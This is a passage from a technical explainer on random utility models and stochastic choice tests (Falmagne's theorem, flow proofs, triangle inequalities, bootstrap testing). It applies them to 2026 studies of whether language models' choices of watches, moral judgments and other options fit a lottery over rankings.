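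McClellon also shows that choice probabilities satisfying regularity always fit a weaker model, in which each set of rankings has a weight that never falls when rankings are added to the set. Unlike probabilities, the weights of two sets with no rankings in common need not add up to the weight of the combined set, so there may be no lottery over single rankings that matches them. Larger sets of options bring polynomials with more terms, and the inequality for each polynomial rules out some choice probabilities that satisfy all the other inequalities.

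### Fiorini's proof

The hard part of Falmagne's theorem is showing that a lottery exists whenever all the polynomials are non-negative. Samuel Fiorini's *A short proof of a theorem of Falmagne* (2004) does this by treating the polynomials as flows through a network.

The ways of removing options one at a time from the full set until none is left form a network. Each set that can occur along the way, including the full set and the empty set, is a node, and each removal is an arc from one node to the next. With three options there are eight nodes and twelve arcs. Every path from the full set to the empty set corresponds to one strict ranking, with the first option removed as the best and the last as the worst. For example, the path for the ranking a, b, c runs from {a, b, c} to {b, c}, to {c}, and then to the empty set.

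The arc that removes x from D carries a flow of K(D, x). The flow is defined this way because, if a lottery exists, K(D, x) is the total probability of the rankings whose paths use that arc. The proof has to show the reverse, that flows calculated from the data can always be divided among paths.

One unit of water leaves the full set, because there each flow is a choice probability and the choice probabilities add up to one. At every node between the full set and the empty set, as much water flows in as flows out:

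Σ K(D, x), summed over x in D = Σ K(D ∪ {y}, y), summed over y outside D.

Saito's lecture note proves this by writing out the polynomials on the left side, which is the outflow, and collecting the terms for each menu E that contains D. Each E contributes (−1)^|E∖D| times the probability that the choice from E falls inside D. That probability is 1 minus the choice probabilities of the options in E that lie outside D. The ones cancel because D leaves out at least one option, so equally many menus containing D have a plus sign and a minus sign. This leaves the terms −(−1)^|E∖D| ρ(y, E) for options y in E but outside D. Since E has one fewer option outside D ∪ {y} than outside D, the sign reverses. For each y, the terms therefore add up to K(D ∪ {y}, y), and the total over all y is the inflow.

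The calculation uses only the fact that the choice probabilities on each menu add up to one, so inflow equals outflow for every chooser, including those whose choices fit no lottery. Turansick (2023), in *On Graphical Methods in Stochastic Choice*, proves the converse. If the flows calculated from a table of numbers balance at every intermediate node, every menu's numbers must add up to the same total.

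Suppose the chooser who violated regularity picks a, b and c from the full menu with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The arc that removes c then carries 0.2 into {a, b}. Of the two arcs leaving {a, b}, the one that removes b carries 0.3 and the one that removes a carries −0.1. The flows in and out still balance, but no set of rankings can have a total probability of −0.1.

Turansick points to several proofs that every complete set of choice probabilities can be written as a weighted sum of rankings if negative weights are allowed. The test is whether the data can also be fitted with weights that are all probabilities. The weights can represent the shares of a committee's members who hold each ranking only if none is negative.

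### Building the lottery step by step

If none of the flows is negative, we can divide the water into paths and get a lottery from them:

1. Calculate every K(D, x) and write it on the arc that removes x from D.
2. Start at the full set and follow arcs with positive flow until you reach the empty set.
3. Write down the options in the order in which you removed them. This is a ranking, and its probability is the smallest flow along the path.
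4. Subtract that probability from the flow on every arc of the path.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until no flow is left.

Step 2 can't get stuck, because if water flows into a node along one arc, some must flow out along another. Step 4 takes the same amount from the inflow and the outflow of each node on the path, so the two stay equal. It also empties at least one arc without making any flow negative, so the procedure must end. By then it has removed the whole unit of water that left the full set, so the probabilities of the rankings add up to one.

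It remains to check that this lottery gives the right choice probabilities. A ranking picks x from D exactly when its path removes x while all of D is still there. That means it removes x from some set E that contains D. The paths that do so for a given E have a total probability of K(E, x), so under the lottery x wins from D with probability

Σ K(E, x), summed over all sets E that contain D.

If we write out each polynomial, the same cancellation of even and odd subsets leaves only ρ(x, D), which completes the proof. In the example that passed the test, K({a, b}, a) is 0.1 and K({a, b, c}, a) is 0.4, and they add up to the required 0.5.

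In the same example, suppose the first path removes a, then b, then c. The flows along it are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.4, so the ranking abc gets the smallest, 0.3. Subtracting 0.3 from each arc on the path leaves 0.1 on the arc that removes a from the full set and nothing on the arc that removes b from {b, c}. The next path that starts with a must therefore remove c second, and acb gets 0.1. This uses up the flow on the first arc, so later paths have to start with b or c. They give 0.2 to bca, 0.1 to bac, 0.2 to cba and 0.1 to cab, as in the table.

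With three options, the order in which we take the paths doesn't matter, because only one lottery fits the choice probabilities. With four or more, different orders can produce different lotteries with the same choice probabilities. The procedure also tends to leave out many rankings. Doignon and Saito's formula for the dimension of the set of possible flows implies that the procedure needs at most 18 of the 24 rankings of four options, and at most 4,098 of the 3,628,800 rankings of ten.

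We can also divide the flow so that it leaves out as few rankings as possible. At each node, we remove the next option at random, with probabilities proportional to the flows on the outgoing arcs. Each arc is then used with probability equal to its flow, so this lottery also fits the data. If every polynomial is strictly positive, the lottery gives every ranking a positive probability. *Irrational Random Utility Models* (2024) states that lotteries using every ranking correspond to strictly positive polynomials, and this is the harder half of that result. The same answers about four options can therefore be represented by a lottery over 18 rankings or fewer, or by one over all 24. Someone who counted each ranking as an agent would get a different number of agents from the same data, depending on how they divided the flow.

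For a chooser who follows Luce's rule, the second method gives the Plackett–Luce distribution. Turansick proves that Luce's rule holds exactly when all the flows are positive and the flows for any two options have the same ratio at every node that contains both. With weights of 6, 3 and 1 for a, b and c, the flows for b and c are 0.3 and 0.1 at the full set and 0.45 and 0.15 at {b, c}, a ratio of three to one at both. A lottery fits the choices in the example that passed the test, but Luce's rule does not, because b and c have equal flows at the full set and flows of 0.3 and 0.1 at {b, c}.

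### Pooling the answers of several choosers

Researchers often pool answers from different people, or from different versions of a prompt, before they calculate choice probabilities. *Irrational Random Utility Models* shows that the value of a Block–Marschak polynomial for such a mixture is the weighted average of its values for the individual choosers, because the polynomial only adds and subtracts choice probabilities. If every chooser passes the test, the mixture passes too, so a failure in the pooled probabilities means that at least one chooser fails.

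*Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) gives an example that combines two people in equal proportions, each of whom already violates regularity alone. When z is added to the menu {x, y}, the first person's probability of picking x rises from 0.2 to 0.3, and the second person's rises from 0.7 to 0.8. Their average therefore rises from 0.45 to 0.55. The paper presents this as a violation of regularity that comes from combining people with different tastes, but the polynomial is −0.1 for each person and therefore also for the mixture.

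Pooling does create a change of favourite in this example. The mixture picks y more often than x when only those two are on offer, but picks x more than half the time from all three. Neither person's favourite changes, since the first prefers y in both menus and the second prefers x in both.

Averaging can also hide a violation. If a polynomial is −0.1 for one chooser and 0.2 for another, it is 0.05 for an equal mixture, so the mixture may pass although the first chooser fails. Similarly, if researchers shuffle the order of the options at every query to a single language model, the pooled choice probabilities may fit a lottery over rankings even though the model's answers to one order do not. They would detect this only by computing the polynomials separately for each order.

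## Testing with missing menus and limited samples

Few experiments cover every menu. Eighteen watches can be combined into more than 262,000 menus, and Chang and colleagues used software to ask about 8,807 of them. A missing menu can make a Block–Marschak polynomial impossible to calculate, because K(D, x) uses the choice probabilities for D and for every larger menu that contains D. Kono and colleagues note that if an experiment covers some menus and all the larger menus containing them, the polynomials for those menus still give an exact test. Most experiments instead use small menus, often only pairs.

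### Pairs of options only

Suppose the data cover only the three pairs formed from a, b and c, and write P(a over b) for ρ(a, {a, b}). If a lottery over rankings exists, then

P(a over b) + P(b over c) + P(c over a) ≤ 2.

By the *triangle inequality*, the probabilities of choosing a over b, b over c and c over a sum to at most 2. Rubinstein and Segal (2012) prove this by counting in *On the likelihood of cyclic comparisons*. No ranking can put a above b, b above c and c above a, because a would then be above itself. Each ranking therefore agrees with at most two of the three comparisons, so the average number of agreements over any lottery, which equals the sum of the probabilities, is also at most 2. Each ranking also agrees with at least one comparison, since otherwise it would contain the opposite cycle, so the sum is never below 1.

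The equal-weight version of the lottery over cities gives the rankings abc, bca and cab a probability of 1/3 each. In this lottery, a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each with probability 2/3, although no single ranking contains a cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox of voting in 1785. Every ranking disagrees with at least one of the three comparisons, so the three probabilities can't add up to more than 2 in any lottery. They add up to exactly 2 here, so no lottery can produce a cycle in which all three are larger. Probabilities of 0.8 each, for example, would add up to 2.4.

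A cycle in three single answers means much less than a cycle in the probabilities. Rubinstein and Segal consider a chooser who draws a new ranking for every comparison. With the three rankings above, the answers form a cycle a third of the time, the highest rate any lottery can produce. Someone who flips a fair coin for each pair gets a cycle a quarter of the time.

### Stochastic transitivity

Strong stochastic transitivity, which every fixed-score noise model satisfies, has two weaker versions. All three apply when a beats b and b beats c, each at least half the time. The strong version requires a's share against c to be at least the larger of those two shares. *Moderate stochastic transitivity* requires, roughly, at least the smaller share, and *weak stochastic transitivity* requires only one half. In the 2/3 cycle, a beats c only one third of the time, so the lottery violates all three.

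Real data usually violate only the strong version of stochastic transitivity. *Is Complexity the Problem?* cites a snack experiment in which people chose KitKat over M&M's 84 percent of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58 percent, and KitKat over fruit snacks 61 percent. Strong stochastic transitivity would require at least 84 percent for the last pair. These choices need not mean that people find chocolate and fruit hard to compare, because a lottery over rankings also fits them. The triangle sum is 0.84 + 0.58 + 0.39 = 1.81, which is below the limit of 2. In the lottery, 58 percent rank KitKat first and fruit snacks last, 39 percent rank fruit snacks first, and 3 percent rank KitKat first, fruit snacks second and M&M's last.

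Some choice patterns can be explained by a hard comparison but not by any lottery over rankings. If a beats b 90 percent of the time, b beats c 90 percent and a beats c 60 percent, weak stochastic transitivity holds. A person who ranks a above b above c but has trouble comparing a with c might choose this way. No population of people with fixed rankings could produce these choices, because the triangle sum is 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.4 = 2.2, which is above the limit of 2.

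### Why triangles stop working at six options

With up to five options, a lottery fits the choices from pairs if and only if every triangle inequality holds. *Revealed Stochastic Preference* (Stoye, 2019) credits this result to a 1980 paper by T. Dridi. The result no longer holds with six options.

Call the six options A, B, C, a, b and c. Suppose each capital letter always beats the two small letters other than its own, so that A always beats b and c, and every other pair splits evenly. All the triangle inequalities hold. But a ranking can't put both a above A and b above B. Since A always beats b, the order would have to be a, A, b, B, which puts a above B even though B always beats a. The same argument applies to any two letters, so each ranking puts at most one small letter above its own capital. The probabilities that a beats A, b beats B and c beats C can therefore add up to at most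 1, but here each is 1/2, so they add up to 1.5.

These choices violate a *fence inequality*. *Primary Facets Of Order Polytopes* (2015) lists several other families, including Möbius ladder and Paley inequalities, but does not try to classify them all because they are so numerous and varied. *Extended Formulations for Order Polytopes through Network Flows* (2017) reports doubts that anyone could find a manageable list for every number of options. Doignon and Saito explain that an efficient description is considered out of reach unless P = NP, meaning that a large class of apparently hard problems has fast solutions.

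Checking strong stochastic transitivity doesn't help either. A taster might almost always recognise the better of two wines if they are at least three places apart in quality, but do only slightly better than chance with closer ones. These choices satisfy strong stochastic transitivity and all the triangle inequalities, but *Is Complexity the Problem?* shows that no lottery fits them when there are seven wines.

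### A condition for any collection of menus

McFadden and Richter found a condition, the *axiom of revealed stochastic preference*, that works whichever menus the data cover. We can state it using bets that each name a menu and one or more of its options, and pay a dollar if the chooser picks one of those options from that menu. For any finite list of bets, including lists with repeats, the axiom requires that the chooser's expected total payout be no higher than the total payout from the single ranking that does best on that list.

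The triangle inequality is one example of the axiom. If we bet on a from {a, b}, on b from {b, c} and on c from {a, c}, no ranking pays more than two dollars. Regularity is another example. If we bet on a from {a, b, c} and on b from {a, b}, no ranking pays more than one dollar. The chooser who violated regularity picked a from the three options 50 percent of the time and from the pair 40 percent of the time, so b was picked from the pair 60 percent of the time. The expected payout is 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 dollars, which violates the axiom.

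Under a lottery over rankings, the expected payout is an average of the payouts for single rankings, so it can't exceed the largest of them. This proves that the axiom is necessary. Stoye proves that it is sufficient in a single paragraph of geometry.

A chooser's choice probabilities can be represented as a point in space, with one coordinate for each option on each menu. Each ranking is also a point, with a 1 for the highest-ranked option on each menu and a 0 for the rest. A lottery over rankings gives a weighted average of these points, and all such averages together form a *polytope*, a solid with flat faces. If no lottery fits, the chooser's point lies outside the polytope, and a plane separates the two. This means we can assign weights to the coordinates so that the chooser's weighted total is larger than that of any ranking.

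We can't yet read the weights as a list of bets, because some may be negative or fractional. To remove the negatives, we add the same number to every weight. The probabilities on each menu add up to one, so this raises the chooser's total and every ranking's total by the same amount. We then replace each weight with a rational number close enough to preserve the gap, and multiply by a common denominator to get whole numbers. A weight of 3 now means placing the same bet three times, and the chooser violates the axiom on this list of bets.

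The argument works whether the points are rankings or any other finite set of fixed ways of choosing, so it would also apply to Berbeglia's mixture of camera buyers, some of whom choose the second most expensive camera.

The axiom is hard to use as a test because there are infinitely many lists of bets to check. Only finitely many matter, roughly one for each face of the polytope, but finding the faces is the same problem that has prevented a full list of inequalities for pairs.

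### Options whose choices nobody records

In some data the missing information follows a pattern that makes a complete, finite test possible. Kono and colleagues give the example of a city where ticket sales show how many people take the bus or the train, but nobody knows how many walk and how many drive. Suppose some districts lack one or more of the four ways to travel, and the shares are as follows (the figures are illustrative):

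| Available | Bus | Train | Walking or driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus, walking | 50% | – | 50% |
| Bus, driving | 50% | – | 50% |
| Bus, walking, driving | 10% | – | 90% |
| Bus, train, walking | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Bus, train, driving | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| All four | 5% | 35% | 60% |

No lottery fits the table, even though none of the polynomials that we can calculate for the bus and the train is negative. According to the first three rows, half of the commuters prefer walking to the bus, half prefer driving to the bus, and 90 percent prefer at least one of them, so 50 + 50 − 90 = 10 percent prefer both to the bus. By the same reasoning, the last three rows imply that 40 + 40 − 60 = 20 percent prefer walking and driving to both the bus and the train. These 20 percent would have to be part of the 10 percent who prefer walking and driving to the bus, which is impossible.

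Kono and colleagues catch such cases by adding a second kind of inequality, which compares flows through the network of sets used in Fiorini's proof. For example, flow can enter the group made up of {bus, walking}, {bus, driving} and {bus, walking, driving} only along arcs that remove the train, and these carry 0.45. The arcs that leave the group by removing the bus carry 0.55, more than enters. Together with the polynomials, these inequalities are necessary and sufficient, and none of them is redundant.

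Economists often combine all the unrecorded choices into a single "outside option". In this example that would hide the problem, because "walking or driving" gets 90 percent when the only other option is the bus and 60 percent when the train is added, and a lottery over rankings of the three options can produce those shares.

### Allowing for sampling error

So far we have treated the choice probabilities as known. Estimated probabilities may violate an inequality by chance even if the true ones satisfy it. For the 2/3 cycle, whose true sum is exactly 2, the estimated sum exceeds 2 in about half of all samples.

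Kitamura and Stoye (2016), in *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models*, measure how far the estimates are from the nearest probabilities that a lottery could produce. If ρ̂(x, D) is the observed share of x on menu D, N is the total number of answers, and the ω(x, D) are positive weights, their statistic is

J = N · min Σ ω(x, D) · [ρ̂(x, D) − p(x, D)]²,

where the sum runs over all the observed shares and the minimum over all sets of choice probabilities p that fit a lottery. J is zero if the estimates themselves fit one.

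To judge whether a positive J is too large to be chance, researchers usually use the *bootstrap*, drawing new samples with replacement from the recorded answers to see how much the statistic varies. The ordinary bootstrap fails here. If the true triangle sum is 1.5, a reasonably large sample almost never produces a sum above 2, so J is nearly always zero, but if the true sum is 2, J is positive half the time. We can't tell from an estimate of 1.95 which case we are in, and the same difficulty arises at every face, edge and corner of a polytope with many faces.

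Kitamura and Stoye solve this by shrinking the polytope slightly:

1. Require every ranking to have at least a small minimum probability, and find the point in the shrunken polytope that is closest to the estimates.
2. Draw bootstrap samples and shift them so that they centre on that point.
3. Calculate the distance of each shifted sample from the shrunken polytope.
4. Compare the original J with these distances. The *p-value* is the share of them that are at least as large.

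If the estimates come close to violating an inequality, the shrinking makes the test treat the true choice probabilities as satisfying it with exact equality. The shrinking has less effect as samples grow. Under the paper's suggested rule for simple samples, the minimum probabilities of all the rankings add up to about 21 percent when each menu has 100 answers, and about 6 percent when each has 2,000.

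The paper applies the test to British households' spending, treating each household's budget as the menu. The estimates lay outside the polytope, but no further than sampling error could explain.

Chang and colleagues use a different bootstrap, the *numerical delta method*. It moves the estimates a small step in the direction of each resampled error and records how fast the distance from the polytope grows. They chose it because every step repeats the same distance calculation, which makes it easier to program.

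### Making the calculation affordable

Computing a p-value may require finding the nearest lottery to each of 10,000 bootstrap samples. The obvious method lists all the rankings, but 13 options have over six billion, and storing only their choices from pairs would take about 61 gigabytes. Chang and colleagues prove that even deciding whether exactly known probabilities fit a lottery is NP-hard when the collection of menus is arbitrary, so no method can be fast in every case unless P = NP.

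Smeulders, Cherchye and De Rock (2021), in *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models*, use *column generation* to avoid listing every ranking. The computer starts with a few rankings and finds the best-fitting lottery over them. It then searches for a ranking that would improve the fit, adds it, and repeats until no ranking helps. The search for the next ranking takes most of the time because it is an NP-hard problem.

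Chang and colleagues speed up that search by using the network of sets. Each ranking is a path through the network, so finding the most useful ranking becomes a shortest-path problem. With 25 options, there are more than 10^25 rankings but only about 34 million nodes, and a graphics processor can work on many nodes at once.

Their other main method uses the polynomials and treats the choice probabilities on missing menus as unknowns. By Falmagne's theorem, a lottery fits the observed menus exactly when we can fill in the missing probabilities without making any polynomial negative. The computer searches for the complete set of probabilities that keeps every polynomial nonnegative and comes closest to the data on the observed menus.

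The network method is faster when the data cover few menus, and the polynomial method is faster when they cover many. In a simulation with 18 options and a tenth of all choice probabilities observed, the polynomial method took 0.14 seconds, while column generation with the older search hadn't finished after 24 hours. Memory is the new bottleneck, because the network doubles in size with every added option. On a graphics card with 32 gigabytes of memory, the network method can handle up to 35 options and the polynomial method up to 24.

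The paper's two applications are a test of two language models and a study of choice overload. If long menus drive people to a default option, the default's share can violate regularity. The choice overload data come from a pilot experiment by Mark Dean and colleagues with 24 options and a default. They cover 301 menus: the default with each other option, the default with each pair of other options, and all 25 together.

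| Choices used | p-value | Fastest earlier method | Network method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default only | 0.108 | 8 hours | 12 minutes |
| All options | 0.139 | 57 hours | 25 minutes |

Neither p-value is below the usual threshold of 0.05, so the pilot does not reject a lottery over rankings. Chang and colleagues then repeated the test on 1,000 random subsets of 12 options plus the default. With all the choices except those from the menu of all 25, which no subset could include, the full data gave a p-value of 0.143. The median for the subsets was 0.423. An experiment with half as many options would probably have looked much more favourable to a lottery.

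### Planning the questions

The choice of menus can matter more than their number. Picks from two menus can contradict each other only if the menus share at least two options. Otherwise, any two picks, one from each menu, fit some ranking. An experimenter who wants a demanding test should therefore include a menu and a larger one that contains it, such as a pair of options and the same pair with a third.

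With three options, probabilities picked at random for the three pairs satisfy the triangle inequality two thirds of the time, so a test on pairs alone would accept most conceivable choosers. Adding the menu of all three options reduces the share that passes to one in 60. The probability for each pair must then fall within an interval as wide as the third option's probability on the full menu, and the product of those three widths averages 1/60.

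The number of repetitions determines how small a violation the test can detect. If each option in a cycle beats the next with probability 0.7, the true sum is 2.1. With 100 answers per pair, the estimated sum has a standard error of about 0.08, and a test of this one inequality at the 5 percent level would detect the violation only about a third of the time. With 2,000 answers per pair, it would almost always detect it. Polynomials with four or more terms need larger samples because each term adds sampling error.

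A test may fail to reject because a lottery fits, because the samples were too small, or because the menus could hardly have revealed a violation. A p-value of 0.139 doesn't distinguish between these. A confidence interval for the distance from the polytope is more informative, and Chang and colleagues show how to calculate one. If the whole interval lies close to zero, the choices on the observed menus are at least nearly those of a lottery. If it extends far from zero, the chooser may be violating the model badly, and the experimenter should collect more answers. Either way, the interval applies only to the menus included in the experiment.

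## Whether language models' answers pass the test

Two experiments from November 2026 tested whether a lottery over rankings could have produced a language model's answers. In the first, two models bought watches, and both failed the test. In the second, five models judged which of two wrongs was worse, and 47 of their 60 sets of judgments failed.

### Buying a watch

Chang and colleagues asked GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash to choose from menus drawn from 18 Apple Watches. They told each model that it was spending its own money and was not an assistant or adviser, and that it had to reply with only the number of one option. In the sample prompt, the options are a 46 mm watch in black for $329 and a 42 mm watch in rose gold for $299.

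The experiment covered every menu of two or three watches, plus a random 3 percent of the menus of each larger size. About two thirds of the 8,807 menus therefore had between 7 and 11 watches. Each model answered 2,000 times per menu, for a total of about 17.6 million choices.

| Model | Distance from the nearest lottery | 95 percent confidence interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 13.390 | 11.942 to 14.836 | 0.000 |
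| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 7.221 | 5.453 to 8.988 | 0.000 |

The distance is the square root of the summed squared gaps between the observed shares and those of the closest lottery, taken over all 8,807 menus. We would get GPT-6 Luna's distance if we took a lottery's shares and moved about 10 percentage points from one watch to another on every menu. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, we would move about 5 points. The real gaps may be uneven; if three quarters of the menus fitted perfectly, the gaps on the rest would be about twice as large.

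Sampling error can't explain distances this large. The intervals extend about 1.4 and 1.8 on either side of the estimates, which is roughly the most that sampling error is likely to move the observed shares from the true ones. The distances are about nine and four times as large, respectively. DeepSeek V4 Flash came closer to a lottery than GPT-6 Luna did, and the difference is significant at the 10 percent level.

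No mix of the 6.4 quadrillion possible shoppers, each with a fixed ranking of the watches, would produce GPT-6 Luna's recorded answers if one shopper were drawn at random to answer each question. The answers therefore contradict the proposal that the model contains many such shoppers. This proposal can be tested with these menus, unlike the story of the coin with two agents inside, which was empty because no run of heads and tails could contradict it.

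The same result rules out every narrower model that is equivalent to some lottery over rankings. A single list of scores with noise can't have produced the answers, and neither can a mixture of several such lists, which Chawla and colleagues fitted to other choices, if the scores and the lists' weights stay the same on every menu.

Pooling answers over shuffled orders of the watches on the page can't have caused the failure. As we saw, pooling can hide a violation but can't create one, so the answers must fail the test under at least one order. A simple habit of picking the first watch on the list wouldn't cause a failure either, because the order of the list is itself a ranking.

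The result covers one kind of product and two models, which Chang and colleagues chose partly for their low cost. The models had to answer with only a number, and might choose differently if they could first write out their reasons. The result also doesn't rule out a committee whose members' preferences depend on the menu, like the camera buyers who take the second most expensive camera offered.

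### Judging which wrong is worse

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) ran the other direct test in *Do large language models rank moral values?* They gave five models pairs of one-sentence scenes and asked which was morally worse. One scene has a boy throwing rocks at cows, and another has a student copying a classmate's exam answers. The scenes came in six sets, from more to less severe. Each set had one scene for each of seven moral principles, such as fairness, loyalty and not causing physical harm, and the models saw all 21 pairs in each set in both orders.

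The researchers read the probabilities of the answers "1" and "2" directly from the models, so there was no sampling error. This gave 12 groups of pair probabilities for each model, one for each combination of set and order. With seven options, the triangle inequalities are not enough to show that a lottery exists, so the researchers searched for a lottery over all 5,040 rankings.

| Model | Groups that fit a lottery, out of 12 | Does the average of the 12 fit? |
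|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 5 | Yes |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5 | Yes |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 3 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | Yes |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | No |

In 36 of the 60 groups that failed, one ranking still agreed with the model's more probable answer in every pair. To fit a lottery over rankings, the answers must also satisfy the triangle inequality, so a model that almost always picks a over b and b over c must also pick a over c almost every time.

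A count of failures doesn't measure how badly the groups failed. With exact probabilities, a tiny miss counts the same as a large one, and the preprint leaves blank the numerical tolerance that separates a pass from a failure. The models also answered with reasoning switched off.

Swapping the order of the two scenes changed the model's ranking or the pattern of its violations in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one set, Grok ranked a driver who swerves to run over a squirrel as the worst of the seven before the swap and second worst after it.

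Pooled answers can be misleading, as the last column of the table shows. None of Gemini's 12 groups fits a lottery, but their average does. Averaging hid violations and also treated different scenes as the same option. For example, a woman throwing her cat across a room and the driver with the squirrel both counted as "physical harm". For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the ranking in the averaged answers didn't match the ranking in any single group. A pass on pooled answers is therefore weak evidence of a lottery. The watch answers were also pooled, over orders, but they still failed the test.

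### Decoys and other added options

Testing with a decoy can be simpler than testing thousands of menus, because one violation of regularity is enough to rule out a lottery. Many experiments use a weaker test and measure only whether the odds between the two original options change. Suppose a and b each get 50 percent, and then a decoy takes 4 percent, all of it from b. The odds now favour a by 50 to 46, but a's share has not risen, so a lottery still fits. The decoy rules out a lottery only if it lifts a above 50 percent.

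The rise also has to be larger than sampling error. The standard error of a difference between two shares near one half is about 7 percentage points with 100 answers to each menu and 1.6 with 2,000.

Several papers report decoy effects in language models. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) cites Itzhak and colleagues, who demonstrated the effect in models trained to follow instructions, but the shifts of 20 to 30 percent it also quotes come from experiments on people. *A Study of Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models in Decision-Making Scenarios*, published in a student journal, found the effect in gpt-4o-mini at temperature 0. At that setting a model gives nearly the same answer every time, so a single switch can be enough to fail the test. If the model chooses b from {a, b} and a from {a, b, c}, no ranking is consistent with both choices.

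*LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a simulation where a language model guides travellers as they learn which road to take. In two of the three settings, only 1 or 2 percent of travellers end up on a third, inferior road, but its presence shifts travellers towards the road that is plainly better than it. Because the shares come from a learning process, they are weaker evidence about regularity than independent answers to two menus would be.

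*Investigating the Impact of LLM Personality on Cognitive Bias Manifestation* (2025) records how often a model picks option A from two options and how often it picks A when a decoy is added. Testing regularity requires this comparison.

The most careful experiment with added options did not find the decoy effect. In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) studied Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. They fixed their hypotheses in advance and made almost 300,000 calls to the model. In most tasks, Jev sorted customers' messages by what the customer wanted. The researchers started with two labels, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one, then added a third.

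Every kind of added label changed the odds between the original two, typically by a factor of 1.2 to 1.7. This happened even when the new label came from an unrelated subject and received at most 0.1 percent of the probability. But a label similar to the wrong answer lowered that answer's probability, whereas a decoy effect would have raised it.

The results for a paraphrase of the wrong answer show how answers can break Luce's rule and still fit a lottery. These are Jev's average probabilities:

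| Label | Without the paraphrase | With the paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 65.6% | 64.0% |
| Wrong answer | 34.4% | 23.6% |
| Paraphrase of the wrong answer | – | 12.4% |

Luce's rule would give an exact copy of the wrong answer the same weight as the original, and the correct answer's share would fall to about 49 percent. Adding the paraphrase lowered it by only 1.6 points. A lottery that ranks the paraphrase first 12.4 percent of the time accounts for both columns. When the paraphrase is missing, 10.8 of those points go to the original wrong answer and 1.6 to the correct one. These figures are averages over 547 messages, so they could hide violations in individual messages.

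Rajput and colleagues also compared Jev with two small models that they ran themselves. One scored each label without seeing the others, and adding a label changed its odds by at most 3 percent. The other was a language model with all the labels in its prompt, and its odds changed by a factor of two to three. A chatbot choosing a watch also reads the whole menu. Longer lists had larger effects on Jev. With 255 labels, most from unrelated subjects, the odds between the original two typically changed by a factor of 2.8.

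### Studies that assume a single utility

Other studies assume that a language model's answers come from one utility function plus noise. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) fitted a Thurstonian model of this kind in *Utility Engineering*. If such a model, with the same values and noise on every menu, had produced the watch answers, they would have passed the test.

Buchanan and Foster assumed that a portfolio's utility is its expected return minus a penalty for risk, and that models' tastes differ only in the size of that penalty. Before fitting the formula, they checked whether the answers of their 12 models were consistent enough to call preferences. When one portfolio offered both a higher return and less risk, every model was more likely to pick it. When they favoured portfolio a over b and b over c, 11 of the models also favoured a over c in at least 95 percent of cases, and Claude 4.5 Haiku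 did so in 86 percent.

These checks use only which option is more probable, after correcting for the order of the options. Like the search for one ranking behind the more probable moral judgments, they don't test whether a lottery over rankings fits the answers. As we saw, a chooser who finds only one of three comparisons hard can pass such a check even though no lottery fits their choices. The checks also leave out the shifts in odds that an inferior third asset caused in all 12 models.

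The formula fitted the seven open-weight models well, explaining between 89 and 98 percent of the variation in the score gaps between portfolios. All 12 models were averse to risk, and the most averse penalised it nearly four times as heavily as the least. But each portfolio in this experiment consisted of just two numbers, and a model that weighs two numbers consistently may be less consistent when comparing watches that differ in size, colour and price.

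In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) had three language models book hotel rooms for a user. They combined seven features, including view, floor and price, into 480 possible rooms and randomly paired the rooms into 240 choices. They then fitted a *multinomial logit*, a fixed-score noise model in which a room's score is a weighted sum of its features. Comparing the weights of view and price gives how much the language model would pay for a better view.

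Economists who study people often prefer a *mixed logit*, in which the weights vary from one chooser to the next. Reusens and colleagues decided against it, arguing that because all the answers came from one network with the same settings, the variation reflected sampling noise and not lasting differences in taste.

That argument reaches its conclusion without a test. A single source can still draw new tastes for each answer, like the delegate whose ranking changes with mood, and a mixed logit could describe it. The models also ran at temperature 0, which leaves almost no sampling noise, so most of the "noise" in the fitted logit must be variation that a weighted sum of features doesn't explain.

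The hotel choices couldn't have revealed a conflict with a lottery over rankings. Each room appeared in only one pair, so whatever a model answered, some single ranking places every chosen room above the one it beat. The only evidence for one utility function is how well the weighted sum fits.

Reusens and colleagues also tried four smaller language models, but the logit explained little of their behaviour. These models tended to pick the first room whatever it offered, and some results implied a preference for higher prices. The main analysis left them out. For the remaining models, the estimates changed with the prompt. Describing the user as a business traveller whose company pays for everything raised the amounts the models would spend, and describing the user as a student on a budget lowered them. A utility function estimated under one prompt may therefore not describe the same language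 model under another.

### Letting the ranking depend on the menu

If fixed rankings can't explain the watch answers, the rankings might change with the menu. A shopper could prefer the cheaper of two watches when those are the only options, but prefer the more expensive one when a third, even more expensive watch is added.

Without further restrictions, this idea can explain any answers. For any single menu, some lottery fits the answers, so we can make up a separate lottery for each menu. The 8,807 menus of watches would then have 8,807 unrelated lotteries, and knowing the first 8,806 would not help us predict the last.

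*DeepHalo* (2026) gives a formula that shows how much freedom this is. It divides an option's utility on a given menu into parts. The first part belongs to the option itself. The rest measure how the other options on the menu raise or lower that utility, first individually, then in pairs, and so on up to all of them together. For 18 watches, the full formula has about 2.4 million parts, one for each option on each possible menu. If choices follow the softmax rule, we can therefore set the parts to reproduce any choice probabilities above zero.

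Keeping only the effects of single options cuts the 2.4 million parts to 324, and the formula then makes predictions. The chooser who picked a from {a, b} 40 percent of the time picked a, b and c from {a, b, c} with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Adding c therefore raised the odds of a against b from 2/3 to 5/3, multiplying them by 2.5. The restricted formula allows this violation of regularity, but it also requires c to multiply the odds by 2.5 when it joins {a, b, d}, which an experiment could disprove.

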